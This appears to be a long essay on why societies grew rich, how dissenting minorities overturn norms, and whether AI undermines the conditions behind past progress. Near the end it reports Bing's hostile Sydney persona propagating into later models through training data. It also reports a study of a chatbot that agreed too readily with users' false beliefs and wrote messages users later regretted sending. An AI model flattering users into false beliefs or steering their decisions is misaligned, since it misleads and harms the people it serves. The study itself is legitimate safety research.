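Such a test would not always favour the present. It would count the fall in child deaths as an enormous gain, but also count losses that most histories of progress leave out. Butterfield thought that if the Protestants and Catholics of the sixteenth century could see the twentieth, they would unite against it. By their standards the decline of religion is a catastrophe, though many people who live without religion don't miss it. A change can most safely be called progress if people at both ends of the period would welcome it.

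This rule is less restrictive than it looks because it gives most weight to the people who were harmed. Most people in England in 1700 probably approved of hanging men for sodomy, but the men who were hanged had strong reason to object.

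## Whether new ideas about commerce and invention made societies rich

Most people in 1700 would have welcomed a higher income, so income is one of the safer measures of progress. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calls the rise in average real income since about 1800 the Great Enrichment. Income per person less than doubled between 1300 and 1700 but has risen eight- to tenfold since 1800, according to Nobel committee charts in the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025). McCloskey often puts the rise at thirtyfold for the richest countries, because price indexes miss much of the improvement in goods such as lamps and medicines.

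A ninefold rise over 225 years is only about 1 per cent a year. Many societies had grown that fast for a few decades before 1800, but their growth then faded. So an explanation has to cover why growth continued as well as why it began. If the explanation is a change in beliefs, culture caused the largest gain in material welfare on record, whereas if it is mostly coal, the gain owes much more to luck.

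### Dignity for traders, explanations for craftsmen

McCloskey thinks societies grew rich because people began to talk differently about buying, selling and inventing. For most of history, nobles and priests looked down on anyone who traded for a living. In the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, and then in Britain, ordinary traders and inventors gained both liberty and dignity. Liberty meant that fewer guilds and officials could stop someone from trying a new method. Dignity meant that a clever person could become a manufacturer without shame, and that neighbours would put up with the disruption this caused. As a result, more people tried new methods and products, customers bought the ones they liked, and competitors copied those.

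Part of her evidence is that words changed meaning. In Shakespeare's time "honest" could mean honourable as a nobleman was, but by Jane Austen's it mostly meant truthful, a virtue a shopkeeper can have. She also argues by elimination: foreign trade was too small to multiply incomes many times over, and England had had secure property rights for centuries before incomes rose.

The argument by elimination is less convincing than it looks, because causes that are each too small to explain the growth alone can multiply one another. Three changes that would each double income on their own could together raise it eightfold. People may also have started to respect merchants because merchants had become rich.

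Joel Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on knowledge. He distinguishes propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, about how to do things. Works in Progress' *What makes Joel Mokyr great* gives the example of a scientist who knows that air has weight and a craftsman who knows how to make a long glass tube. Together they can make a barometer, but neither can make much progress alone.

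Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) links lasting growth to knowing why inventions work. People can invent something by trial and error, but without that knowledge they have little idea what to try next. Mokyr thinks earlier waves of invention died out for this reason. In his account, the English philosopher Francis Bacon persuaded educated people in the early seventeenth century that they should study nature to improve human life. Scientific societies, public lectures and cheap manuals then brought scholars and craftsmen together.

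Mokyr also thinks Europe's competitive market for ideas helped. Europe had many rulers, so none could suppress an idea everywhere, but scholars across the continent read one another's work. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence when a Dutch printer published his last major book in 1638.

The main objection to Mokyr is that several famous inventors knew very little science. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright, who built the first great cotton mills, had been a barber. Mokyr can reply that propositional knowledge includes plain facts and measurements as well as theories, but such a broad definition makes it harder to show that an invention did not depend on this knowledge.

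The two accounts have different implications for whether culture tracks human interests. Bacon's followers meant to make life better, so if Mokyr is right, part of the gain was deliberate. McCloskey's traders mostly meant to make money, but their customers could refuse a bad product, so the benefit to other people was not purely accidental.

### Coal, colonies and Parliament

Robert Allen, whose estimates of early poverty appear above, explains the timing by prices. Suppose a machine does the work of two people and costs £30 a year to buy, fuel and repair. Where workers earn £20 each, the owner saves £10 a year. Where they earn £10, he loses £10, so nobody there has a reason to buy the machine or spend years developing it. Where coal is cheap, the machine costs less to run and the owner saves more. Once engineers cut its annual cost to £15, it becomes profitable in low-wage countries too,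 and industry spreads.

Allen (2009) notes in *Engels' pause* that real wages in eighteenth-century Britain and the Low Countries were higher than anywhere else in Europe or Asia. The part of the Low Countries that had plenty of coal, now Belgium, industrialised soon after Britain, which fits the view that high wages and plentiful coal encouraged mechanisation. But spinning was one of the first jobs that machines took over, and the economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that women and children who spun by hand earned very little. If so, high wages can't have been the reason to mechanise it. Prices also affect which inventions are worth making, but they don't explain why anyone is able to make them.

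Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, around the lower Yangzi, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its workshops and imported sugar and cotton grown by enslaved people on plantations in the Americas. Pomeranz calculates that replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland in Britain.

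This is a strong argument that British industry could not have grown as it did on British land alone, but a weaker explanation of why industry began. Spain and Portugal had huge American empires and industrialised late. Planters also grew more cotton largely because British mills had machines to spin it, and by then most of the mills' cotton came from the United States, which Britain no longer ruled.

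Other economists stress institutions. In 1688 England's Parliament replaced one king with another and then kept much tighter control of taxes and borrowing. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this let lenders and investors trust the government not to seize their money. Their best evidence is that the government paid 14 per cent interest on a loan in 1693 and about 3 per cent in the 1730s. Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues add that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then pressed for limits on royal power in countries where the monarchy was already fairly weak.

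*How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that 1688 mattered because it removed vetoes that had held back growth for centuries, freeing people who wanted to build things. North instead emphasized restraints on the king. Timing is a problem for both explanations, because English productivity seems to have started growing around 1600, long before the revolution, and sped up most in the nineteenth century, long after it.

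These explanations are compatible. Prices and coal help explain why Britain industrialized first, but they do much less to explain why growth continued for two more centuries, or why Switzerland became rich with hardly any coal and no colonies. Useful knowledge is a much stronger explanation for these, since a country can import coal and cotton but needs people who know how to use them.

### Measuring a belief in progress

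Mokyr's evidence mostly concerns leading thinkers, but artisans built the machines. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a belief in progress in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

Almelhem and colleagues (2024) explain the method in an earlier draft. A program finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same books, ignoring word order. It found 60 of these groups, or topics, including one with "acid", "carbon" and "sulphur" and another with "trade", "money" and "bank". The researchers chose nine topics to represent the language of science, religion and political economy, which here covers law and government as well as trade. They placed each remaining topic by how often it appeared alongside those nine. Each book then gets three shares that add up to 100 per cent. Martin Clare's *The Motion of Fluids*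 (1735), for example, is 43.7 per cent science, 28.6 per cent political economy and 27.7 per cent religion.

The researchers classified works by language rather than subject, which can give odd results. Of 16 famous works they checked, Newton's *Principia*, the founding text of modern physics, had the most religious language.

A book's progress score is the share of its words that come from a short list: "progress", "advance", "improvement", "rise", "stride", "amelioration" and "betterment". The researchers left out words with a separate scientific meaning, such as "momentum", and words not yet in use when Newton was born. They also gave each book an industrial score, using words from the indexes of five Victorian handbooks of machinery. "Crane" counts for more than "coal" because it appears more often in the indexes.

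The published article has three main findings. The languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Books that mixed the languages of science and political economy became more progress-minded during the Enlightenment. From the eighteenth century, books with more industrial language were also more progress-minded, especially if they also mixed science and political economy. In the draft, books in purely scientific language scored about average or lower for progress-mindedness. So the belief in progress seems to have been strongest among people who wanted to put science to practical use, as Mokyr would expect.

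Some of these books were plainly meant for a wide public. Clare promised in the subtitle that even "the Unlearned" would understand the book. Edward Saul, also writing in 1735, addressed countrymen who had bought a barometer to give "themselves and their Parlours an Air of Philosophy" and wanted to know what its readings meant.

Books about trade may score highly partly because "rise" and "advance" can describe prices and loans as well as human improvement. The researchers got similar results with a word list drawn from a 1708 dictionary, but that list also includes "advance". The dates are uncertain too. The draft, which used 173,031 works, put the separation of science from religion in the late seventeenth century, more than half a century earlier than the published article does.

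The later date matters because British industry was also beginning to grow in the mid-eighteenth century. If books and factories changed at about the same time, either could have changed the other. Many of the books that scored highest for both industry and progress were about railways. In an 1831 report on a proposed line between Limerick and Waterford, the engineer George Stephenson promised that railways would bring Ireland a "direct and obvious gain". Locomotives had already been shown to work by then, so his optimism was a result of invention.

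Even if the books had changed well before the factories, that would not prove that the books caused industry to grow. Writers may have seen the growth coming, just as guidebooks to a seaside town may multiply the year before its railway opens because everyone can see the track being laid. Something else, such as growing trade, could also have produced both more machines and more hopeful readers. Almelhem and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their statistics as an accounting exercise that shows what went together and when.

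Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, looks more directly at how new ideas might have led to growth. He used a language model to compare about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800 with earlier and later works. Titles then were often as long as a short abstract. From these comparisons he estimated how innovative each work was, and how much technical works drew on science and scientific works on technology. In the early seventeenth century, works that borrowed from the other field were no more innovative than others, or even less so. From around 1740, they tended to be more innovative.

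A general change in writing style could produce the same pattern, so Koschnick checked whether borrowing from fields such as poetry, drama and travel writing had the same effect, and found that it did not. Rewriting all the titles in a plain style also made little difference to the results. This is good evidence that science and craft began to help each other when Mokyr thinks they did. It doesn't show how much of the growth in income resulted from this, and Koschnick accepts that coal and wages may also have mattered.

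Both studies cover only England, but explaining why England came first requires comparing it with other countries. *When "Innovator" Was an Insult Rather Than a Compliment* (Stefanski 2026) makes such a comparison using more than 23,000 books. In 1548 the English government threatened to imprison anyone who made unauthorised changes to church ceremonies, and "innovator" remained an accusation for two centuries afterwards. Stefanski finds that countries where hostility to innovation fell earlier or further usually produced more notable scientists and inventors. McCloskey and Mokyr would both predict this, although successful inventors could also have made their countries friendlier to invention. Dutch books would be a useful test because the Netherlands industrialised late. If belief in progress became as common in them as in English books, ideas alone were not enough.

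### Who gained first

The new ideas clearly benefited some of the people who took them up. Arkwright died very rich, and Saul's readers could show off their barometers. So people's own choices explain much of how these ideas spread. But new machines also hurt people who never chose them. From 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, smashed machines at night. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent in troops.

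For a long time, most workers gained little. Allen calculates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's figures for shorter periods, the worst years came at the start of the nineteenth century. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

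| Period | Growth in output per worker, per cent a year | Growth in real wages, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Owners of capital did much better. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half.

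Allen thinks this lag in wages was part of how industry grew. The new machines made capital scarce, so profits rose. Factory owners saved much of their profits and bought more machines. The supply of capital took decades to catch up with what the new technology could use, and wages started to keep pace with output only after it had. Other economists put more blame on wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Rapid population growth probably held wages down too, just as the shortage of workers after the Black Death had raised them.

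Economic historians disagree about whether capitalists took the gains. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster than output per head, though Allen finds his figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer data and finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. He agrees that what workers could buy grew more slowly than what they produced. Both can be true if the prices of what workers bought and what they made moved differently. A weaver's pay might buy far more cloth than before but only a little more bread, and since he spends most of it on bread, he is hardly better off. Crafts's result does make it less likely that employers were keeping a growing share of income.

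Sixty years was far shorter than the millennia it took European farmers to regain the height of foragers, but still longer than most people's working lives. Someone who started work in 1780 could have spent his whole career among the inventions that made his great-grandchildren rich while his own pay rose by about 0.2 per cent a year.

Wages began to catch up before the reform of 1867 gave many working men the vote, so workers could share in the gains without political power. Their share depended on employers wanting their labour. Each new mill or railway needed people to run it, and once there was enough capital, employers had to pay more to get them.

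## How dissenting minorities change norms

McCloskey thinks societies grew rich after people stopped looking down on trade. That leaves open how contempt that nearly everyone shared, or seemed to share, could end. People who object to a common norm usually have good reason to keep quiet, yet some norms that had lasted for centuries disappeared within a generation.

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that harm does not lead to a rule against it unless someone campaigns for one. He called such campaigners moral entrepreneurs, and he did not mean it as praise. His examples included the Americans who campaigned to ban alcohol and the federal officials who campaigned against marijuana in the 1930s. He noticed that a successful campaign also creates jobs for enforcers, who then have a reason to keep finding offenders.

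In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained why such campaigns can succeed so suddenly. People hide unpopular opinions, as Bentham did with his essays on sodomy, so everyone overestimates a norm's support. As the marches grew in the autumn of 1989, East Germans who had kept quiet for years discovered how many of their neighbours agreed with them, and in November the Berlin Wall opened. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such rapid change a norm cascade, because each person who adopts the new norm makes the next more willing to do the same.

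### Why similar crowds behave differently

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

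Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks the window, nobody else is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when r = F(r). Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. By the same logic, the survival of an old norm doesn't show that people like it.

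Real crowds are probably less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. If anyone in the second square joins on a whim, the two people with threshold 2 will follow, and the riot will spread to everyone. But Macy and Evtushenko also describe conditions in which a cascade succeeds even though the group has little interest in the result.

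### Experiments on tipping points

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority has to be to change an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for the face, and the pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

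In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, and by the end an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and use of the new name reached at least 72 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A rough calculation shows why a few more confederates matter. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 15 per cent of partners are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, the chance that at least seven of a person's last 12 partners were confederates is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, but if there are too few confederates, converts go back to the old name before they can win anyone over.

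Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent figure to be universal, since people in real life are often attached to their customs. The new name was no better than the old one, which matters more to the question of whether culture serves people. The confederates won because there were enough of them and they never gave in. Centola and colleagues point out that governments could use the same method, and cite research on people the Chinese government rewards for anonymously posting patriotic comments, a job that AI agents could now do.

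Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied norms that had become harmful. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, mostly of 20. In each round everyone chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one people's rewards changed until everyone would have earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was highest for the first people to change. If b is the gain from choosing the better colour and p is the maximum penalty, someone who doesn't expect to influence others should switch once the share who have switched reaches

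0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

If b is 4 and p is 10, for example, the tipping point is 30 per cent.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 per cent | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from switching | 30 per cent | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23 per cent | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | about 40 per cent | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43 per cent | 5 of 6 |
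| Public information about what most people prefer | 43 per cent | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early adopters of the winning colour | 43 per cent | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43 per cent | 1 of 6 |

Participants who could set the penalty themselves tended to raise it, which kept most of their groups on a colour that almost nobody wanted any longer. Even in groups that did change, most of the people who switched first earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue. A poll helped a great deal because it showed people that others were ready to switch too.

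Group loyalty can stop the process. For *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022), Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar experiment around the 2020 American elections, marking the choices with either neutral labels or partisan images. The markings did not affect the payoffs. Groups with neutral labels moved quickly to a new norm once the researchers gave them reason to, while groups with partisan images remained in costly disagreement.

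The environmental writer George Monbiot has cited the 25 per cent figure as grounds for hope, but *Social tipping points are probably overrated* disputes that optimism. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (2025) and found average tipping points of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical studies, within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. These averages describe only minorities that became majorities, so they don't show how often minorities of that size fail. According to the model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a norm, do very little or cause a backlash, depending on how burdensome the new behaviour is and how much people care about fairness.

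### How footbinding ended

For centuries, Chinese mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the sole and wrapped the feet so tightly that they could not grow normally. The pain lasted for years, and by one estimate a tenth of the girls died. Many parents disliked the custom but thought no respectable family would accept a bride with unbound feet. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) compares these parents to an audience in which everyone is standing. They would all be more comfortable sitting down, but anyone who sits alone can't see the stage.

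The arithmetic of blue and green also applies to foot-binding. In an invented example, natural feet are worth 3 to a family, and being able to marry a daughter into any household is worth 10. Families that have given up binding accept only unbound brides, and the rest accept only bound ones. If 20 per cent have given it up, binding is worth 80 per cent of 10, or 8, and natural feet are worth 3 + 2 = 5, so parents go on binding. Natural feet become the better choice once more than 35 per cent have given it up. If reformers persuade parents that natural feet are worth 6, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

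China's 1665 imperial ban on footbinding failed despite severe penalties. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise guaranteed that unbound girls would have someone to marry. Chinese reformers took up the idea, and one society eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the rate of footbinding fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919.

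Later researchers doubt that the pledges did this in the countryside. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, argue that villagers bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at handwork such as spinning, and stopped when factories made this work worthless. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with more than 7,000 women, mostly from inland villages. Girls who made goods for sale were more likely to have had bound feet, but girls who had heard of the government's bans were no less likely to have had them. Earlier research on these women found that, in most places, bound feet did not help them marry into richer families.

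That last result weakens Mackie's explanation less than it seems to, because most of these women grew up while the custom was already collapsing, when bound feet should no longer have mattered much to a match. The evidence on work has problems too. In *How moral progress happens* (2022), rosehadshar compares the two explanations and notes that Bossen and Gates find the odds of footbinding about doubled for girls who did handwork for income, while Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, using mostly the same data, find an increase of only about a quarter. Girls with bound feet also spun no more yarn in a day than other girls.

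The evidence from Taiwan is better and supports both sides. The share of women there with bound feet fell from about 68 to 11 per cent between 1905 and 1920, as sugar growing created farm work for women. In *Sweet Unbinding*, Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021) found that more women unbound their feet where sugarcane spread further. They used the routes of railways that carried only cane to check that cane was the cause. But campaigns had discouraged parents from binding young girls' feet even before the sugar boom. As Mackie's theory predicts, footbinding was also less common among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group, where they lived among more Hakka, whose men did not look for brides with bound feet.

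It seems likely that campaigners hastened the end of footbinding, especially in the cities, but that the custom was also becoming expensive. rosehadshar reaches much the same conclusion and thinks factory work would eventually have ended footbinding anyway.

### Honour and the opinion of other countries

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out in *The Honor Code* (2010) that the arguments against footbinding were already old when people began to act on them. In his view, educated Chinese turned against it when they came to feel that it disgraced their country in foreign eyes. He gives similar accounts of duelling and the slave trade. The reformers did appeal to national pride, but Appiah's account leaves out the economic changes. Concern for honour also doesn't reliably improve norms, since families bound their daughters' feet for the sake of honour and some men still kill their sisters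 for it.

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages by which a norm spreads between countries. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once about a third of countries have done so, many others follow in a "cascade", often without much pressure at home, because they want to look respectable. Finally, people take the norm for granted. Their example of a cascade was the ban on landmines, which about 60 governments supported in May 1997 and about twice as many signed that December.

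Governments that adopt a norm for appearances may do little more, as when Mauritania abolished slavery but took about 25 years to make owning people a crime. A norm can also lose support before people come to take it for granted. In 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, which fits Buchanan and Powell's view that moral concern shrinks under threat.

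### Campaigns that did harm

The missionaries borrowed their pledge from American campaigners against alcohol, whose movement later won Prohibition, which took effect in 1920. Drinking fell at first, but gangsters took over the trade, and Americans repealed the ban in 1933. Campaigners thus used the same technique to promote a change that almost everyone now admires and a ban that voters soon regretted.

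Other campaigns did much more harm. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and many saw themselves as humane, scientific reformers. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

In 1966, Chinese students who called themselves Red Guards set out to destroy old customs and ideas. They killed more than 1,700 people in Beijing in August and September alone. Mao's support made them much more than a committed minority, but hidden preferences and cascades help explain how denunciations spread. People denounced colleagues they respected because silence had become dangerous, and each denunciation made it harder for the next person to refuse.

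An optimist could argue that cascades still favour people's interests on the whole, because a norm that many people secretly hate is easier to overturn than one they like. The blue and green experiment supports this, since groups moved toward the colour that paid them more. But the Red Guards show that a cascade can also create a norm that people are afraid to criticise. The argument also requires the people whose thresholds matter to be the ones the norm affects, but few of the people who voted for sterilisation laws were at risk of being sterilised.

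### What might stop the harmful ones

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has written about the campaign against slavery, thinks the testimony and protest of the people harmed can change norms. Powerful people easily convince themselves that an arrangement that benefits them is just. Enslaved people who petitioned, fled or rebelled made this belief harder to keep up. Eugenics fits her argument well. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in 1927 in the case of a young woman named Carrie Buck. Her lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses on her behalf.

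Testimony can identify a harm without showing that the proposed remedy will work. The wives of heavy drinkers had a real grievance, but Prohibition was still a mistake. People may also fail to recognise a harm if they have never known anything else. Mackie describes interviews with Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation, in which the cutter removes much of a girl's external genitals and closes most of the opening. They said they urinated normally, but when the interviewer asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes.

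Open argument may be another safeguard. The best experimental evidence for it is the poll that helped five of six groups abandon blue, but that result shows the value of knowing what others want more than the value of debate. Everyone in those groups also ended up wanting the same thing. Open argument can take decades to defeat a bad idea, as it did with eugenics, which spread through universities and elected legislatures in countries with a free press.

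Reformers can also try a new norm in a small community first. In the 1990s, villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, publicly pledged to give up female genital cutting. Nearby villages discussed the idea and made their own pledges. Mackie recounts that the reformers there had never read his article about China. A pledge doesn't prove that every family stopped, but people could see whether others kept the non-binding pledges and whether uncut girls still found husbands. Trials are less useful when nobody learns from them. About a dozen American states banned alcohol in the 1850s and most soon dropped the bans, yet campaigners later won a national ban.

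A society can make its mistakes easier to undo. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* uses a model to show that people who always oppose the majority can help a population abandon a bad choice and return to it if it becomes the best one again. Committed campaigners, by contrast, may keep pushing after circumstances change. There is little direct evidence that real societies work this way, and some changes should not be easy to undo, since rules that protect people are worth making hard to repeal.

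Prohibition lasted only 13 years, even though it was part of the Constitution, which is very hard to amend. Virginia's legislature could have repealed its sterilisation law at any time, but the law lasted 50 years. Millions of voters wanted to drink alcohol, while the people whom Virginia sterilised were mostly poor, and many lived in institutions.

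## Whether AI would remove the conditions behind past progress

Having a say in the law, as drinkers did under Prohibition, is one of several conditions that help people keep good customs and get rid of bad ones. The explanations of progress rely on five:

1. People choose which customs to keep, and pass them on themselves.
2. Rulers need people's work, military service and consent.
3. Communities differ and compete, so harmful customs can lose out to better ones.
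4. Dissenters can win other people over.
5. Culture changes slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them.

On the choice view, progress depends on people being the ones who choose, hearing from dissenters and having time to learn. On the dependence view, it depends on what rulers need and on competition to remove ruinous customs. On Hanson's account, it depends on competition and slow change. AI could weaken all five conditions, though it could also strengthen some of them.

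### Who makes and passes on culture

Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still decided what to print and film. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could take over every part of the process. An AI system can write a song, recommend it to listeners and discuss it with them, and developers may then use the song to train the next system. Songs and beliefs would then spread partly because AI systems handle them easily, whether or not they benefit people.

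Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, and it was spread mostly by people who found it fascinating. But it also persisted in the models without anyone having to remember or imitate it.

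People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. A chatbot can offer more patience and affection than many people get from their friends, and AI can tailor a story to one reader at almost no cost. As more of social life runs through AI, opting out may become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer. Human culture could flourish and still lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now reach wider audiences although their peoples remain marginal in the surrounding states. In the worst case, an ideology that kills or impoverishes its followers could still spread, because it would no longer need living believers.

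In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take personal decisions out of their hands.

A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Most often, the chatbot had agreed too readily with a user's claim, for example that relatives or government agents were spying on them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. There were signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some sent messages that the chatbot had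 written for them and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

These rates are low, but users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a problem for the choice view, which depends on people usually being right about what helps them. Among conversations that users rated, risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who gave ratings. The study covers one company's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work for that company, and the other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

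AI could also help people choose better. An assistant that explains the evidence could help them judge practices whose benefits come late, such as boiling water. Sharma and colleagues counted only the risks, so their study cannot show whether AI's benefits outweigh them.

### Whether rulers still need people

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and carry out the law, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end all three kinds of dependence. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend little on its citizens for revenue, much like an oil state. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their agreement, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began. AI could also replace the officials and judges who now use discretion when they apply the law.

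One remedy would be for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. The objection, which seems right, is that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. However, people who still had the vote could use it to defend their payments, as pensioners do.

Labour's share of income, the part of an economy's earnings that goes to workers, is one possible sign of their leverage. In the United States it fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, stood at 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026)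 forecasts that 2026 will be the first year this measure falls below half since records began in 1929.

These figures are weak evidence that AI has reduced workers' leverage, because labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. If wages make up 53 per cent of total income and grow by 4 per cent while all other income grows by 10 per cent, labour's share falls to 51.6 per cent.

Workers' share of US national income began falling long before current AI. It peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Michael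 Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs that it was replacing some younger ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

Workers can have a lot of leverage without earning much. Power-station engineers earn a tiny share of a country's income but could shut the country down in a day. A series of strikes that failed because AI kept the businesses running would be a better sign of lost leverage than a fall in workers' share of income.

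AI could also increase some people's leverage. Barr thinks cheap, widely available AI could help small businesses compete. But if a few companies keep control of the technology, most of the gains may go to their owners.

### Variety between groups

Hanson already worries that the world has too few cultures, and people who all rely on the same few AI models may produce work that is even more alike. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) model how this would affect the growth of skill. They compare people who use AI as a complement, asking it for advice but doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work.

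In each round, everyone copies the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and people copy the best of these in the next round. Call the best person's skill z, the typical shortfall of a copy α, and the spread of the copies β. If N people copy the same person, the model implies that their average skill will be about z − α + 0.58β, while the best of them can expect to reach

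z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

In one of the paper's examples, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute halves both. The table applies these cuts to an invented group of 1,000 people with α = 10 and β = 2.

| How everyone uses AI | Average skill, compared with the old best | Best skill, compared with the old best |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −8.8 | +5.0 |
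| As a complement | −6.9 | +6.2 |
| As a substitute | −4.4 | +2.5 |

People who let AI do the work are more skilled on average, so others copy how they use it. But hardly any of them do anything exceptional, so the whole group improves more slowly.

In the simulations, substitution took over when anyone could copy anyone. When people mostly copied members of their own group, the groups that used AI as a complement had time to pull ahead, and the other groups then copied them. Across a wider range of runs, this happened reliably only if more than about 90 per cent of contacts were within the group. Real groups are seldom that closed, and AI translation may open them further. Closed groups would also be slower to learn useful practices such as hand-washing from one another.

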